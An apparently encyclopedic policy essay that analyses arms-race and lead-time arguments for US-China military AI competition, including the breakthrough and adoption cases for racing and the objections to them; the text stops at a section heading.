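# Arms-race reasoning and lead-time arguments in military AI competition

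## What the argument claims, step by step

In an arms race, two or more states build up their military capability in response to one another, faster than they otherwise would. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons after the Second. Since the mid-2010s, politicians, defence officials and AI companies have applied the term to artificial intelligence, mostly to the competition between the United States and China. Arms-race reasoning, which tends to accompany the term, is the inference that because a rival is advancing, or may be, one's own side must advance faster, whatever the other drawbacks. Lead-time arguments concern how long armed forces need to put a new technology to use and whether a state that starts late can still do so in time.

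On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in the American armed forces and intelligence agencies. He wrote that America's competitors had kept developing and deploying military AI while earlier administrations slowed its adoption at home. He ordered agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay", but also ordered testing and safeguards. He promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". That promise contains two separate claims, that the advantage will be decisive and that it will last, and either could be true without the other.

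### Five premises

Spelled out, the argument that a state must race has five premises:

1. A rival is close behind, or already ahead.
2. A lead in AI models becomes a lead in fielded forces.
3. That lead would decide a war or a crisis.
4. The side behind could not catch up in time.
5. Racing improves one's own chances by more than it costs.

The conclusion "we must race" depends on every step of the argument, which is easiest to see by removing the steps one at a time.

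If a rival is ten years behind and gaining slowly, the leader can test its systems properly, fix what breaks and still field them first. But governments have misjudged leads before. In the late 1950s, American politicians were alarmed by a "missile gap", a Soviet lead that did not exist. Leads in AI are usually measured by comparing frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. In an interview, Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security policy at the AI company Anthropic, estimated that American companies were six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. He thought the lead might be nearer 18 months if Chinese developers did not use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks of all such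 figures what the lead is in, how large it is and how long it will last, and a figure in months gives only its size.

Even a real lead in models may never reach the troops, and here two similar terms cause a good deal of confusion. A lead is the margin between rivals, in months or years. Lead time has nothing to do with rivals: it is the time one side needs to get from the decision to develop a capability to its use by trained forces. The last part of it, from a working model to regular use, is the fielding time. What matters in a war is the fielded lead, or how much earlier one side has the capability in regular military use:

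fielded lead = lead in models + rival's fielding time − own fielding time

In an invented example, country A has a model seven months before country B, but A's forces need 36 months to put it to use and B's need 24. A's fielded lead is 7 + 24 − 36 = −5 months, so B has the capability first even though A had the better laboratory.

The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* cites assessments that open Chinese models trail the best American ones by three to six months, and calls that lead "effectively meaningless" in military terms because armed forces take years to absorb AI. This doesn't quite follow, because the lead survives if both sides are equally slow. Long fielding times hurt the leader only when its own are longer than the rival's, or when they vary so much between programmes that a margin of a few months becomes negligible.

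Next, the fielded lead has to matter to the outcome. A year's lead in using chatbots to write supply reports, for example, would not decide a war. In its modest form, the claim is that the lead would be enough to win a particular war or make the rival back down in a particular crisis. In its strong form, the claim is that the lead would give its holder what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough superiority to achieve complete world domination. The United States alone had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not come to rule the world, though it did not try to, and whether it could have is a separate question. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, means the strong form when he warns in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness*, that authoritarian governments could use sufficiently advanced AI for "world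 conquest".

The argument also requires that being first bring a benefit beyond that of having the technology, which economists call a first-mover advantage. Drones that steer themselves when the enemy jams their radio link are useful whenever they arrive. But with a tool that finds unknown flaws in foreign computer networks, the side that has it first can break in and plant hidden access before the other side learns to fix them.

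The argument also assumes that the rival cannot catch up in time, meaning before the war or crisis in which the lead would count. If the rival draws level after eight months and nothing happens in those eight months, the leader has gained little from its effort to move fast. The premise also applies when one's own side is behind, though people who use it seldom mention this. If China were already ahead and the side behind could never catch up, an American effort to speed up would be pointless. Anyone who argues that the United States must move faster because China leads is therefore assuming that a state can still close a gap, and the argument is consistent only if the point after which catching up becomes impossible lies in the future.

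All of this can be true and racing can still be a mistake. Let *p* be the chance of being ahead when it matters if one races, and *q* the chance if one proceeds at an ordinary pace. Let *V* be the value of being ahead at that moment, and *C* everything that racing adds in costs and risks. Racing makes sense only if

(*p* − *q*) × *V* > *C*

If the rival responds by sprinting too, *p* may be barely higher than *q*. *C* also includes much more than money. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) names three dangers: the rival may win anyway, the race may set off a war, and humans may lose control of the AI they are racing to build. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, took the opposite view of the balance of risks in a 2026 strategy memorandum for the Department of War, the renamed Department of Defense. He wrote that "the risks of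 not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but gave no estimate of either risk. Alignment here means that a system reliably does what its makers intend.

Someone who finds each of the first four premises 70 percent likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance that all four hold at about 24 percent. A defender of racing may answer that 24 percent is enough when the country's survival is at stake. That is a fair answer, because a large enough *V* can justify racing despite a lot of doubt. But *C* tends to grow with *V*. Bauschard asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy, alliances and logistics.

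### Three kinds of AI

Part of the difficulty is that AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses across the whole economy, rather than a weapon like a battleship. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) compares it with electricity and the internal combustion engine. A lead in such a technology can matter enormously. Scharre notes that in 1790 Europe had about a quarter of world manufacturing and China about a third, but by 1900 Europe had 62 percent and China six. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land. But that lead came from adopting industrial technology across whole societies over a century, so it is a poor model for an advantage that depends on who has the best AI system at a given moment.

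People who talk about a race conflate at least three kinds of AI: narrow military systems, general models that armed forces use, and a superintelligence that does not exist.

Target recognition and drone autonomy are narrow AI, which works only within a specific domain. Getting from a model to a fielded force is the easy step here, because engineers build the software into a weapon from the start. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) points out that Russia and Ukraine both already deploy drones that can identify and destroy targets without a human's explicit permission. It is also plausible that rivals are closely matched, and that such systems may well decide an engagement, or in large numbers perhaps a campaign. The weak premise is that the side behind could not catch up. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), signed by thousands of AI researchers,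 called for a ban on autonomous weapons and warned that they would spread. It argued that they need no rare raw materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them, and they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". If that forecast is right, nobody keeps a monopoly for long, and whether rushing is worthwhile depends on more ordinary matters, such as how often a rushed system hits the wrong target.

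General models are the chatbots and agents that companies build for everyone and that armed forces then adapt. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how US Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, used Anthropic's model Claude in Operation Epic Fury through Palantir's Maven Smart System. For these models, a close rival is a reasonable assumption whichever estimate of the lead is used. Turning a better model into a better force is much harder. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* gives an example from the spring of 2026, when an AI-assisted intelligence report falsely flagged a Chinese ship as carrying parts for nuclear weapons and nearly set off an American operation to board it. Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, told the reporter that an analyst had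 apparently used a chatbot, which was not designed for targeting. The outlet is partisan and the details may change, but Lynch's distinction between a chatbot and a targeting system holds regardless, even for a model that is six months better at everything.

Cyber operations are probably the exception. There the model does much of the work itself, so fielding can be quick, and Chhabra chose cyber capabilities as his example of why six to nine months "really matters". The claim that a rival could not catch up looks weak for general models, if only because distillation helps the follower. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* goes further and denies that AI has any single threshold that brings a decisive, "let alone permanent", advantage. That may be true of every model so far, but no one can know whether it will be true of future models.

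The argument also involves hypothetical forms of AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans, so one system could plan a campaign, write the software for it and analyse the intelligence. Superintelligence would be far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Rendall and colleagues suggest it would perhaps be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or field mice. A few researchers maintain that AGI already exists. Superintelligence has not yet been developed, but Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that some experts thought it might arrive as soon as 2027.

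A decisive and lasting lead, which is doubtful for drones and chatbots, becomes plausible for superintelligence, because AI that speeds up the development of better AI (recursive self-improvement) could widen a small lead into a large one. Even Arbel and Tokson, who reject the idea of a race, treat this as the one potential case for a durable lead in AI capability, although they doubt that the returns would be steep enough. Other premises are weaker for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race for it. No one knows how such a system would turn into fielded forces, because factories and procurement offices would still be obstacles, at least at first. Haste is also most dangerous here, because it risks losing control of the system altogether.

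Much of the argument's force comes from unstated shifts between three technologies. Drones are the evidence that fielding can be quick, general models are the evidence that the rival is close, and superintelligence is the source of a lead that no one can reverse. But none of the three clearly satisfies all five premises.

### The phrase "AI arms race"

Scharre begins his account of the phrase "AI arms race" with the open letter on autonomous weapons, which its organisers announced at an AI conference on 28 July 2015. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that hosts the letter, reported 20,171 signatories in an early count, including 2,981 AI and robotics researchers. The signatories used the phrase to warn against a race in weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. They saw the question as whether to start such a race or prevent it, and they wanted a ban on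 offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

Officials soon began using the phrase for the opposite purpose. In 2018 Michael Griffin, then an under secretary of defense, argued for more investment by saying that there might be an AI arms race but that the United States was "not yet in it". By 2020 Will Roper, who ran acquisition for the US Air Force, was warning of the dangers of falling behind in a "digital arms race with China". Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and found that researchers tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, though they accept that it could include one in military applications.

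The object of the race then shifted from weapons to AI in general. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and set global dominance as the goal. The theme appears in both parties, and the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer has warned that if America falls behind China on AI, "we will fall behind everywhere". Companies make a similar case. In written testimony to the Senate, Chhabra (2025) urged policies to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Arbel and Tokson document that technology lobbyists have cited the race with China as a reason to stop American states from regulating AI at all.

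In January 2026 Hegseth treated "the AI arms race" as a fact in an official strategy directive, which set out what the race required of programme managers' system architectures. In September, as Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, was calling for a slower pace, Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

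## Two arguments for racing

Trump did not explain what winning AI would mean, and people who want the United States to race give two different answers. According to the breakthrough argument, someone will eventually build AI far beyond human ability, and the first state to have it will gain a military lead no rival can reverse. According to the adoption argument, racing makes sense even without a breakthrough, because the armed force that learns faster and updates its equipment more often gains some advantage each time. Officials tend to use the two arguments together, since both are reasons to hurry. But they rest on different premises, so evidence that refutes one may not affect the other.

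### The breakthrough argument

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) helped make "decisive strategic advantage" a standard term in debates about AI. Ten years later, Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* described what such an advantage might look like in military terms. Once superintelligence exists, he expects its owner to run it as billions of automated scientists, engineers and technicians, each much smarter than the best human ones, and to apply them to military research. They would make a century of military progress in less than ten years. At that pace, an army that started with horses and trenches would have modern tanks after a couple of years, supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years after that, and stealth and precision weapons a couple of years later still.

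Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what such a gap does in battle. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, at least as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. Aschenbrenner estimates that the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. The coalition had guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, better reconnaissance, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. Aschenbrenner argues that a decisive advantage requires nothing more exotic than this.

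The next step is a multiplication, although he does not write it out:

gap in technology = speed-up in research × lead

If research runs ten times as fast as before, a lead of two or three years becomes a gap of 20 or 30 years, which is the gap Iraq faced, but a six-month lead becomes a gap of only five years. Iraq also faced weapons that the coalition had already bought and trained with, so the comparison holds only if production and training speed up along with research. Aschenbrenner expects production to keep pace because robots would build the factories and then work in them, though he concedes that unforeseeable frictions might slow everything down.

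He nevertheless thinks that a lead of mere months could be decisive if AI improves itself fast enough. In those months, AI might go from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. The side that got there first could shut down enemy forces by hacking them, threaten every opposing leader with a limited number of drones, or develop a biological weapon and keep the cure to itself. These methods need little hardware, so their fielding time could be short. Without them, it is hard to see how a few months would be enough.

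Aschenbrenner argues that the advantage would be decisive even against China, which, unlike Iraq, could retaliate with nuclear weapons. He describes three capabilities that a superintelligence might plausibly achieve, though he has no designs for any of them. Better sensors and analysis would find the quietest submarines and the mobile missile launchers, the weapons a state counts on to survive a first strike. Millions of mouse-sized drones would slip across the border and sabotage nuclear forces on the ground. Robot factories would produce thousands of interceptors for every missile the enemy could launch.

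*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), puts dates on the submarine example. If AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030, then by 2040 the field would have advanced by a century at the old rate. The United States plans twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry its nuclear missiles. Before the last of them was first deployed, detection science would be fifty years past the point that planners expected at the end of that submarine's service life. AI might make this possible by helping to discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, because superconducting sensors are extremely sensitive to the magnetic disturbance that a metal hull causes. Nobody has confirmed such a discovery, and the tenfold speed-up is a supposition. Pruet and colleagues admit that researchers have made very few measurements of AI's effect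 on science and have no sound way to project it forward.

The same paper also illustrates how a small lead in planning could suddenly make a large difference to what each side can safely do. Many military plans contain traps, moves that look attractive but turn out badly several steps later. If a trap closes at the tenth step, an AI that reliably plans nine steps ahead has little advantage over one that plans eight, because neither can detect the trap. If the better system improves to eleven steps, its owner can start setting traps that the other side cannot detect.

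The breakthrough argument also depends on there being a rival close enough to worry about. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought American laboratories were well ahead, but he expected China to compete seriously once its leaders grasped what was at stake. China could build more, since in the previous decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and he thought power would limit the largest data centres more than chips would. He also believed that someone could explain the key ideas behind a leading model in an hour's phone call, and that Chinese spies would find it very easy to get into American laboratories. They might even copy a finished model and use it to start their own run of self-improvement with less caution. Aschenbrenner therefore wants the laboratories secured as urgently as he wants them to move fast, because a lead is useless if a rival can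 quickly copy it, and racing without better security would mostly speed up both sides.

### Why second place would be worse

Aschenbrenner accepts the drawbacks of a race mainly because of what a dictatorship could do with superintelligence. It could impose its will abroad, and at home it could run an army and a police force of obedient robots. It would then no longer have to fear coups and uprisings, as every past dictatorship has, and its rule might be permanent. He says his objection goes beyond a belief that American values are better. He doesn't know what the right values are, and he wants the future to be shaped by institutions that can notice and correct their own mistakes.

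His other reason concerns safety. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead allows a country to slow down to reduce the danger of losing control of AI. Suppose the developers need to stop for six months at a critical moment to make sure that they can trust the system. With a two-year lead, they could do so and still be 18 months ahead. With a two-month lead, they would end up four months behind, so they would probably not stop. He adds that once America was clearly going to win, it could offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for rules against the spread of dangerous AI.

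But if Chhabra is right that American companies are six to nine months ahead, a six-month pause would use up most or all of their lead. The argument also works only if a country uses its lead to be cautious, because a country that tries to keep every month it gains gets no safety from the lead.

Aschenbrenner thinks the two sides could not simply agree to go slowly. The arms control treaties of the 1980s left both superpowers with thousands of nuclear weapons, so a government that cheated by building a few more would have gained very little. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a secret crash programme could win the contest, and each side would know that the other was tempted to start one. He may be underrating what inspectors could do, but his argument is consistent, because an agreement is harder to trust when the breakthrough it restrains is more decisive.

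### The Commission's Manhattan Project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) is probably the closest thing to an official statement of the breakthrough argument. The programme to acquire AGI was the Commission's top recommendation to Congress (The Washington Times, 2024). The Commission defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which comes close to what others call superintelligence. It asked Congress for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and wanted the Secretary of Defense to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which would give the project national priority for supplies.

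Its general premise is that whichever country secures a lead in key technologies will tip the balance of power, particularly in technologies that reward early movers. But the part of the chapter on the consequences for the United States does not mention AGI. It says that AI could help both countries' armed forces analyse data, make decisions faster and find targets. Those are good reasons to care about military AI, but they have little to do with a Manhattan Project for AGI. The Commission also judged that the United States already led in models, advanced chips and cloud computing.

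Two commissioners explained some of the reasoning in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). Michael Kuiken argued that everyone seemed to be heading for AGI and that it was critical for the United States to get there first. He had told his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that it was further ahead than they thought. This is prudent up to a point, especially as Pruet and colleagues warn that important discoveries might happen inside a data centre, where outsiders could observe very little. But if policymakers always assume this, no evidence that China is behind could justify slowing down.

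Axios also asked about the danger of humans losing control of AGI. Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government have it than the Chinese, and that there were "definitely risks along the way". His reply addresses who should have AGI but not whether anyone could control it, and if no one could, it matters much less who gets it first. Randall Schriver, the Commission's vice chair, said he would worry more about Americans being complacent while China "surged ahead".

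### The adoption argument

The adoption argument depends much less on assumptions about future inventions. Its most persistent advocates include Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Ylli Bajraktari, who together led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). They say they warned in 2019 that the AI revolution and renewed great-power rivalry would test American military superiority. The commission's 2021 final report called for work with allies on both "innovation and adoption", and treated AI as one part of a competition across many new technologies.

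Schmidt and Bajraktari then set up the Special Competitive Studies Project, which in 2022 proposed a strategy called Offset-X. In American defence planning, an offset strategy uses technology to cancel out an enemy's strengths, such as greater numbers, instead of matching them. The original Offset-X called for small, dispersed units linked by networks, close teamwork between people and machines, better software than the enemy's, and forces that could keep working under attack.

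*Offset-X Evolved* (Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues, 2025) updates the strategy after three more years of war in Ukraine. Its starting point is almost the opposite of Aschenbrenner's. In their opening letter, Schmidt and Bajraktari write that the most advanced technology now comes from commercial companies and that many innovations no longer give anyone a lasting advantage. If every advantage fades, a force has to keep producing new ones. Software makes this possible because a force can update it in nearly real time, whereas a ship or an aircraft stays much as it was built. AI is needed because no human staff could take in all the sensor data or direct a million drones. The paper concludes that a force that can improve its equipment and tactics overnight "will crush" one that is stuck with procurement cycles of several years.

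A made-up example shows how small improvements could add up to an advantage. Suppose a drone maker writes software that defeats enemy jamming, and the enemy needs six weeks to find an answer. A force that fields a new version every four weeks always has something the enemy has not yet answered. A force that fields one every 24 weeks enjoys an advantage for six weeks and then spends 18 weeks using drones the enemy knows how to stop. As a rough formula:

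share of time with an advantage = enemy's time to adapt ÷ own time between updates

The share cannot go above one, so once a force updates faster than the enemy can adapt, updating even faster does not increase its advantage by this measure. Each update can be modest. Under the formula, a force can also lose its advantage without slowing down if the enemy learns to adapt in two weeks instead of six.

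Hegseth built the Department of War's strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 on much the same idea. "Speed wins", he wrote, because military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future". He told the department to treat cycle time and adoption rates as "decisive variables". Cycle time is how long it takes to change something, field it and learn from the result, and adoption rates reflect how readily troops take it up. The aim is to push out updates "faster than the enemy can adapt", the same condition as in the drone example.

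Most of the memorandum is about removing causes of delay. Hegseth wanted small teams to compete with one another and get feedback from operators within days. He wanted systems with standard interfaces, so that engineers could replace one component without the original contractor's help. He set up a board that meets monthly and can waive rules not required by law, and he set a deadline for bringing new commercial models into service. One project, Open Arsenal, is supposed to turn intelligence about an enemy into weapons in hours instead of years. He also insisted that adding AI to existing routines would not be enough, and that units should rebuild their procedures the way they would have designed them if today's AI had existed at the time.

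The adoption argument depends on the United States being able to learn faster than China, and its supporters disagree about the reasons to think it can. Hegseth believed that America already led in the military use of AI, and he listed among its advantages two decades of operational data that he said no other armed force could replicate. But Schmidt and Bajraktari think that the lessons of Iraq and Afghanistan are "quickly losing relevance". If they are right, much of that data may come from the wrong kind of war. Lyons and colleagues also found that the department's progress in integrating new technology was uneven.

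### What Ukraine shows about learning speed

Ukraine is the best available test of the adoption argument. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, describes an industry that makes 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day and releases new versions within weeks, because manufacturers and programmers work directly with units at the front. By his figures, drones now cause 70 to 80 percent of Russian casualties. In December 2025 the American defence department announced a plan to raise its production of military drones to 300,000 by 2027, a number Ukraine would make in 15 to 30 days at its current rate.

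Some of Ferguson's numbers come from Ukrainian commanders, who have an interest in reporting good news, and one of his claims about casualties comes from a private conversation with an investor in Ukraine's defence industry. He also attributes Ukraine's success partly to Russian incompetence. Still, quick learning has clearly helped a smaller country hold off a much larger one. But after more than four years, Ukraine has not crushed Russia, which has also learned to mass-produce drones. The war supports the claim that a slow force will suffer badly much more than it supports the claim that a fast one will win outright.

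Learning speed is not enough on its own either. Nuclear weapons aside, Ferguson names four things that will determine military power in the age of AI and drones: the capacity to make drones, the quality of a country's AI and data centres, access to training data, and the ability to use all this despite opposition from established interests. China does well on the first two, and he expects its manufacturers to make between 8 and 15 million drones in 2026. Its weakness is training data, because it has not fought a war since 1979. He still regards China as the most obvious beneficiary of the change, and thinks America's position depends on whether it can overcome its reliance on old equipment and old suppliers.

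Lyons and colleagues illustrate the danger with an invented war over Taiwan in 2027, which the United States loses. For months China sends out ships and aircraft on exercises that look like rehearsals for an invasion. American forces go on alert but cannot stay on alert indefinitely, and more and more of their ships and aircraft need repair. When China attacks, cyber attacks disrupt supplies as far away as the continental United States, and swarms of autonomous drones help China strike at long range and hunt submarines. China wins by making better use of technology much like today's, without superintelligence. The story was written to persuade and cannot show that such a defeat is likely, but it helps explain why delay in peacetime is so dangerous according to the adoption argument. A force that has not learned to change quickly before a war may not have time to learn during it.

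People inside government make the same point about their own institutions. Many of the senior national security figures interviewed by Pruet and colleagues named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared an armed force that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

### A lead that prevents a war

Many people who want American superiority hope never to use it. They want a lead large enough to deter China from attacking Taiwan or anyone else. Offset-X set out to "restore deterrence" and deny China its theory of victory, the plan by which it expects to win. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission likewise warned that China's technological progress might erode deterrence in the Pacific.

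The reasoning fits in a line. A government that weighs the matter coolly will attack only if

*s* × *G* > *K*

where *s* is its own estimate of the chance of success, *G* is what it would gain, and *K* is what the attack would cost it. A rival's lead in AI can lower *s*, which strategists call deterrence by denial, or raise *K*, which they call deterrence by punishment. If the gain is worth 100 and the cost is 30, an attack looks worthwhile at any chance of success above 30 percent. An American lead that brought China's estimate down from 40 percent to 20 would prevent the war without anyone firing a shot.

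This version requires less of the technology than the others do. America would only have to make China doubt that it could win. It would not need to be able to disarm China, or even be sure of winning itself. Lyons and colleagues therefore reject supremacy over every adversary as "presently unrealistic" and too expensive, and argue that an offset strategy can be enough.

It has its own difficulty, because *s* is the rival's estimate. Foreign officers can count aircraft carriers, but they cannot easily see that an enemy's targeting software has improved. Revealing a capability may also destroy the advantage it gives. A government that reveals hidden access to a foreign network, for example, will soon lose that access. Pruet and colleagues say it is difficult to decide when to reveal secret capabilities. Hegseth's memorandum includes a deterrence project, Project Grant, which is meant to replace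 "static postures and speculation" with "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". This sounds like an attempt to learn what impresses an adversary, though the memorandum describes the project in only one sentence.

Even if an established lead deters attack, building one may provoke it. If China put its chances of winning at 40 percent today and expected a growing American lead to cut them to 20 percent within three years, it would have a reason to attack now. The danger is greatest when the expected lead is decisive. Aschenbrenner himself predicts strong incentives to disable an enemy's data centres before the enemy gains a permanent lead.

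### A short lead or a sustained one

How long a lead has to last depends on which argument is right. For the breakthrough argument, a short lead is enough if it comes at the right moment. If a state had superintelligence eight months before its rival and used that time to make itself unassailable, it would not matter that the rival then got the same system. The adoption argument requires a smaller lead, but one that never lapses. If a force learned fastest in 2026 but slowest in 2028, its earlier lead would be of little use in a war that began in 2028. Deterrence has the greatest need for an unbroken lead, because the attacker chooses when to attack.

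Pruet and colleagues trace the disagreement to how AI's abilities will improve as developers add computing power. If they improve gradually, a state that is somewhat behind can safely wait and adapt. If they improve in jumps, a small lead just before a jump could be decisive. In an intermediate case, AI becomes extraordinary at a few things while remaining ordinary at others, which they suggest may already be happening in cyber operations. None of the people they interviewed was confident they could predict the outcome.

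The arguments also differ over what happens to the loser. Only the breakthrough argument supports the claim that a state which falls behind can never recover. If Schmidt and Bajraktari are right that advantages wear off quickly, a slow force can recover by learning to move faster, as long as it survives while it is weak. Falling behind might still mean losing Taiwan, but that is a different kind of loss from permanent subjection, and preventing it justifies smaller risks.

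The two arguments can lead to conflicting policies. Aschenbrenner would concentrate computing power and guard the best models as state secrets. In a short race, the most important factor is how quickly a country can turn its data centres to a single purpose. Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring that delay, since a country with more computers might still be slower to mobilise them in an emergency. Hegseth wants to give the latest models to three million soldiers and civilian staff, on systems that outside companies can connect to. That is a sensible way to learn quickly, but every additional user and supplier is another possible source of leaks. A government that believed both arguments would have to decide which models to keep secret.

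## Two arguments against racing

Opponents of racing dispute both sides of the inequality (*p* − *q*) × *V* > *C*. Some argue that *V*, the value of being ahead, is smaller than it looks, because rivals copy new technology and because what a country does with AI matters more than when it gets it. Others argue that racing raises *C* by making war and accidents more likely, and may hardly improve the chance of winning if the rival speeds up too. Many people hold both views, though they are in some tension. If a lead in AI were worth little and everyone knew it, no government would start a war over it. The second objection therefore depends on governments believing that the lead is valuable, whether or not it is.

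### A lead worth less than it looks

The political scientist Michael Horowitz set out much of the first objection in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), where he likened AI to the internal combustion engine and electricity, as Scharre later did. He was writing only about narrow AI, much of which does the same job for civilians and soldiers. Tagging objects in holiday photographs, for example, is basically the same task as tagging them in drone video. If the algorithms armed forces need are similar to those companies develop for shops and farms, armed forces everywhere can adopt them quickly, and whoever was first will struggle to stay ahead. Horowitz thought the competition might come to involve many countries, as it did in steel and chemicals in the late 19th century.

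Horowitz also doubted that the inventor gains most. Britain's Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was the best in the world at fighting with battleships and saw the carrier as a way to supply them with spotter planes. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as mobile airfields and transformed naval warfare. Horowitz's adoption capacity theory holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money and reorganisation it requires. Leading forces often find the reorganisation hardest, because it is difficult to argue for upheaval in an organisation that thinks it is already winning. He feared that the United States would invent the technology and others would use it better.

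But Horowitz allowed for a different outcome. The most important military uses of AI might have no civilian counterpart, and rivals find it harder to imitate technology from defence research. Or the computing power might become so expensive that only the richest countries and companies could afford it. In either case the first mover would gain more, and a country that failed to adapt would lose more. Both outcomes look partly right so far. Central Command adapted a commercial model, as the first would suggest, but very few companies can afford to train such models, as the second would suggest.

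Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, applies a similar idea to whole economies. His diffusion theory holds that great powers rise by spreading general-purpose technologies widely, and that inventing them first matters much less. Diffusion here includes the spread of a technology through the organisations that use it, as well as from one country to another. As a rough formula:

national gain = gain per user × share of the economy that uses it

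Suppose country A invents a technology that makes any firm 30 percent more productive, and country B gets it four years later. Ten years after the invention, a fifth of A's economy uses it and half of B's does. Productivity has risen 6 percent in A and 15 percent in B, although A had a four-year lead.

History gives this some support. Scharre notes that between 1830 and 1890 income per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but rose by only 7 percent in Russia. Germany is the more useful example because it started industrialising after Britain. In 2023, Ding and Allan Dafoe concluded from earlier general-purpose technologies that countries were unlikely to turn advances in AI quickly into military dominance, according to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025).

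This is a much bigger problem for the breakthrough argument than for the adoption argument, whose supporters already believe that use matters more than invention. They differ from Ding mainly on timescale. He describes changes in national power over decades, while Schmidt and Bajraktari worry about software updates in the middle of a war. Aschenbrenner would object that a superintelligence, unlike electricity or any other earlier technology, could perhaps help with its own adoption, for example by redesigning factories to make better use of it.

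Even with superintelligence, a small lead may not be enough to dominate rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. People who want to race seem to assume that at some level a state could dominate every rival, including one a single level behind. But perhaps no single step matters that much, and a state at level 30 could dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. A lead of a few months would then be decisive only if AI advanced many levels in those months and the rival did not use them to steal the model or sabotage the data centre.

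Arbel and Tokson object to the idea that anyone can win a military AI race. America's AI Action Plan promises that the country will win in AI as it won the space race. The space race had a clear end when astronauts planted a flag on the Moon, but military AI has no such endpoint because both sides keep accumulating dangerous capabilities. Arbel and Tokson see only three ways to make a victory permanent. The winner could conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research and monitor it continually afterwards, or threaten it with annihilation so credibly that it submits permanently. If officials intend to do one of these, they should tell the public.

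Arbel and Tokson accept that some technological leads last. Leads in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the most advanced chips, have lasted for decades because they depend on factories, enormous investment and manufacturing skills that are hard to write down. They expect AI knowledge to leak faster, partly through distillation and other copying. Their argument is strongest against people who talk about winning. Hegseth could agree that the race has no finish line and still want to be ahead at every point.

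### A lead at the right moment

A supporter of racing could concede nearly all of this and reply that a temporary lead can still cause permanent damage if a crisis comes while it lasts. If China took Taiwan in a month with better drones, American forces that caught up a year later would face an occupied island. Arbel and Tokson accept that military research can bring "a temporary battlefield advantage", but their conclusion that a temporary lead offers "only minimal rewards" seems too quick, because a great deal can happen in a few months of war.

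A temporary lead is much less useful for deterrence, because the attacker chooses when to attack. Suppose a state leads for eight months in every 24. If crises came at random, it would be ahead in one crisis in three, but an enemy who could see the pattern would attack during the other 16 months.

The reply also reduces what the winner stands to gain. Someone who defends racing for the sake of Taiwan can't then justify a serious risk of human extinction by saying that the loser can never recover.

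### A security dilemma, if not an arms race

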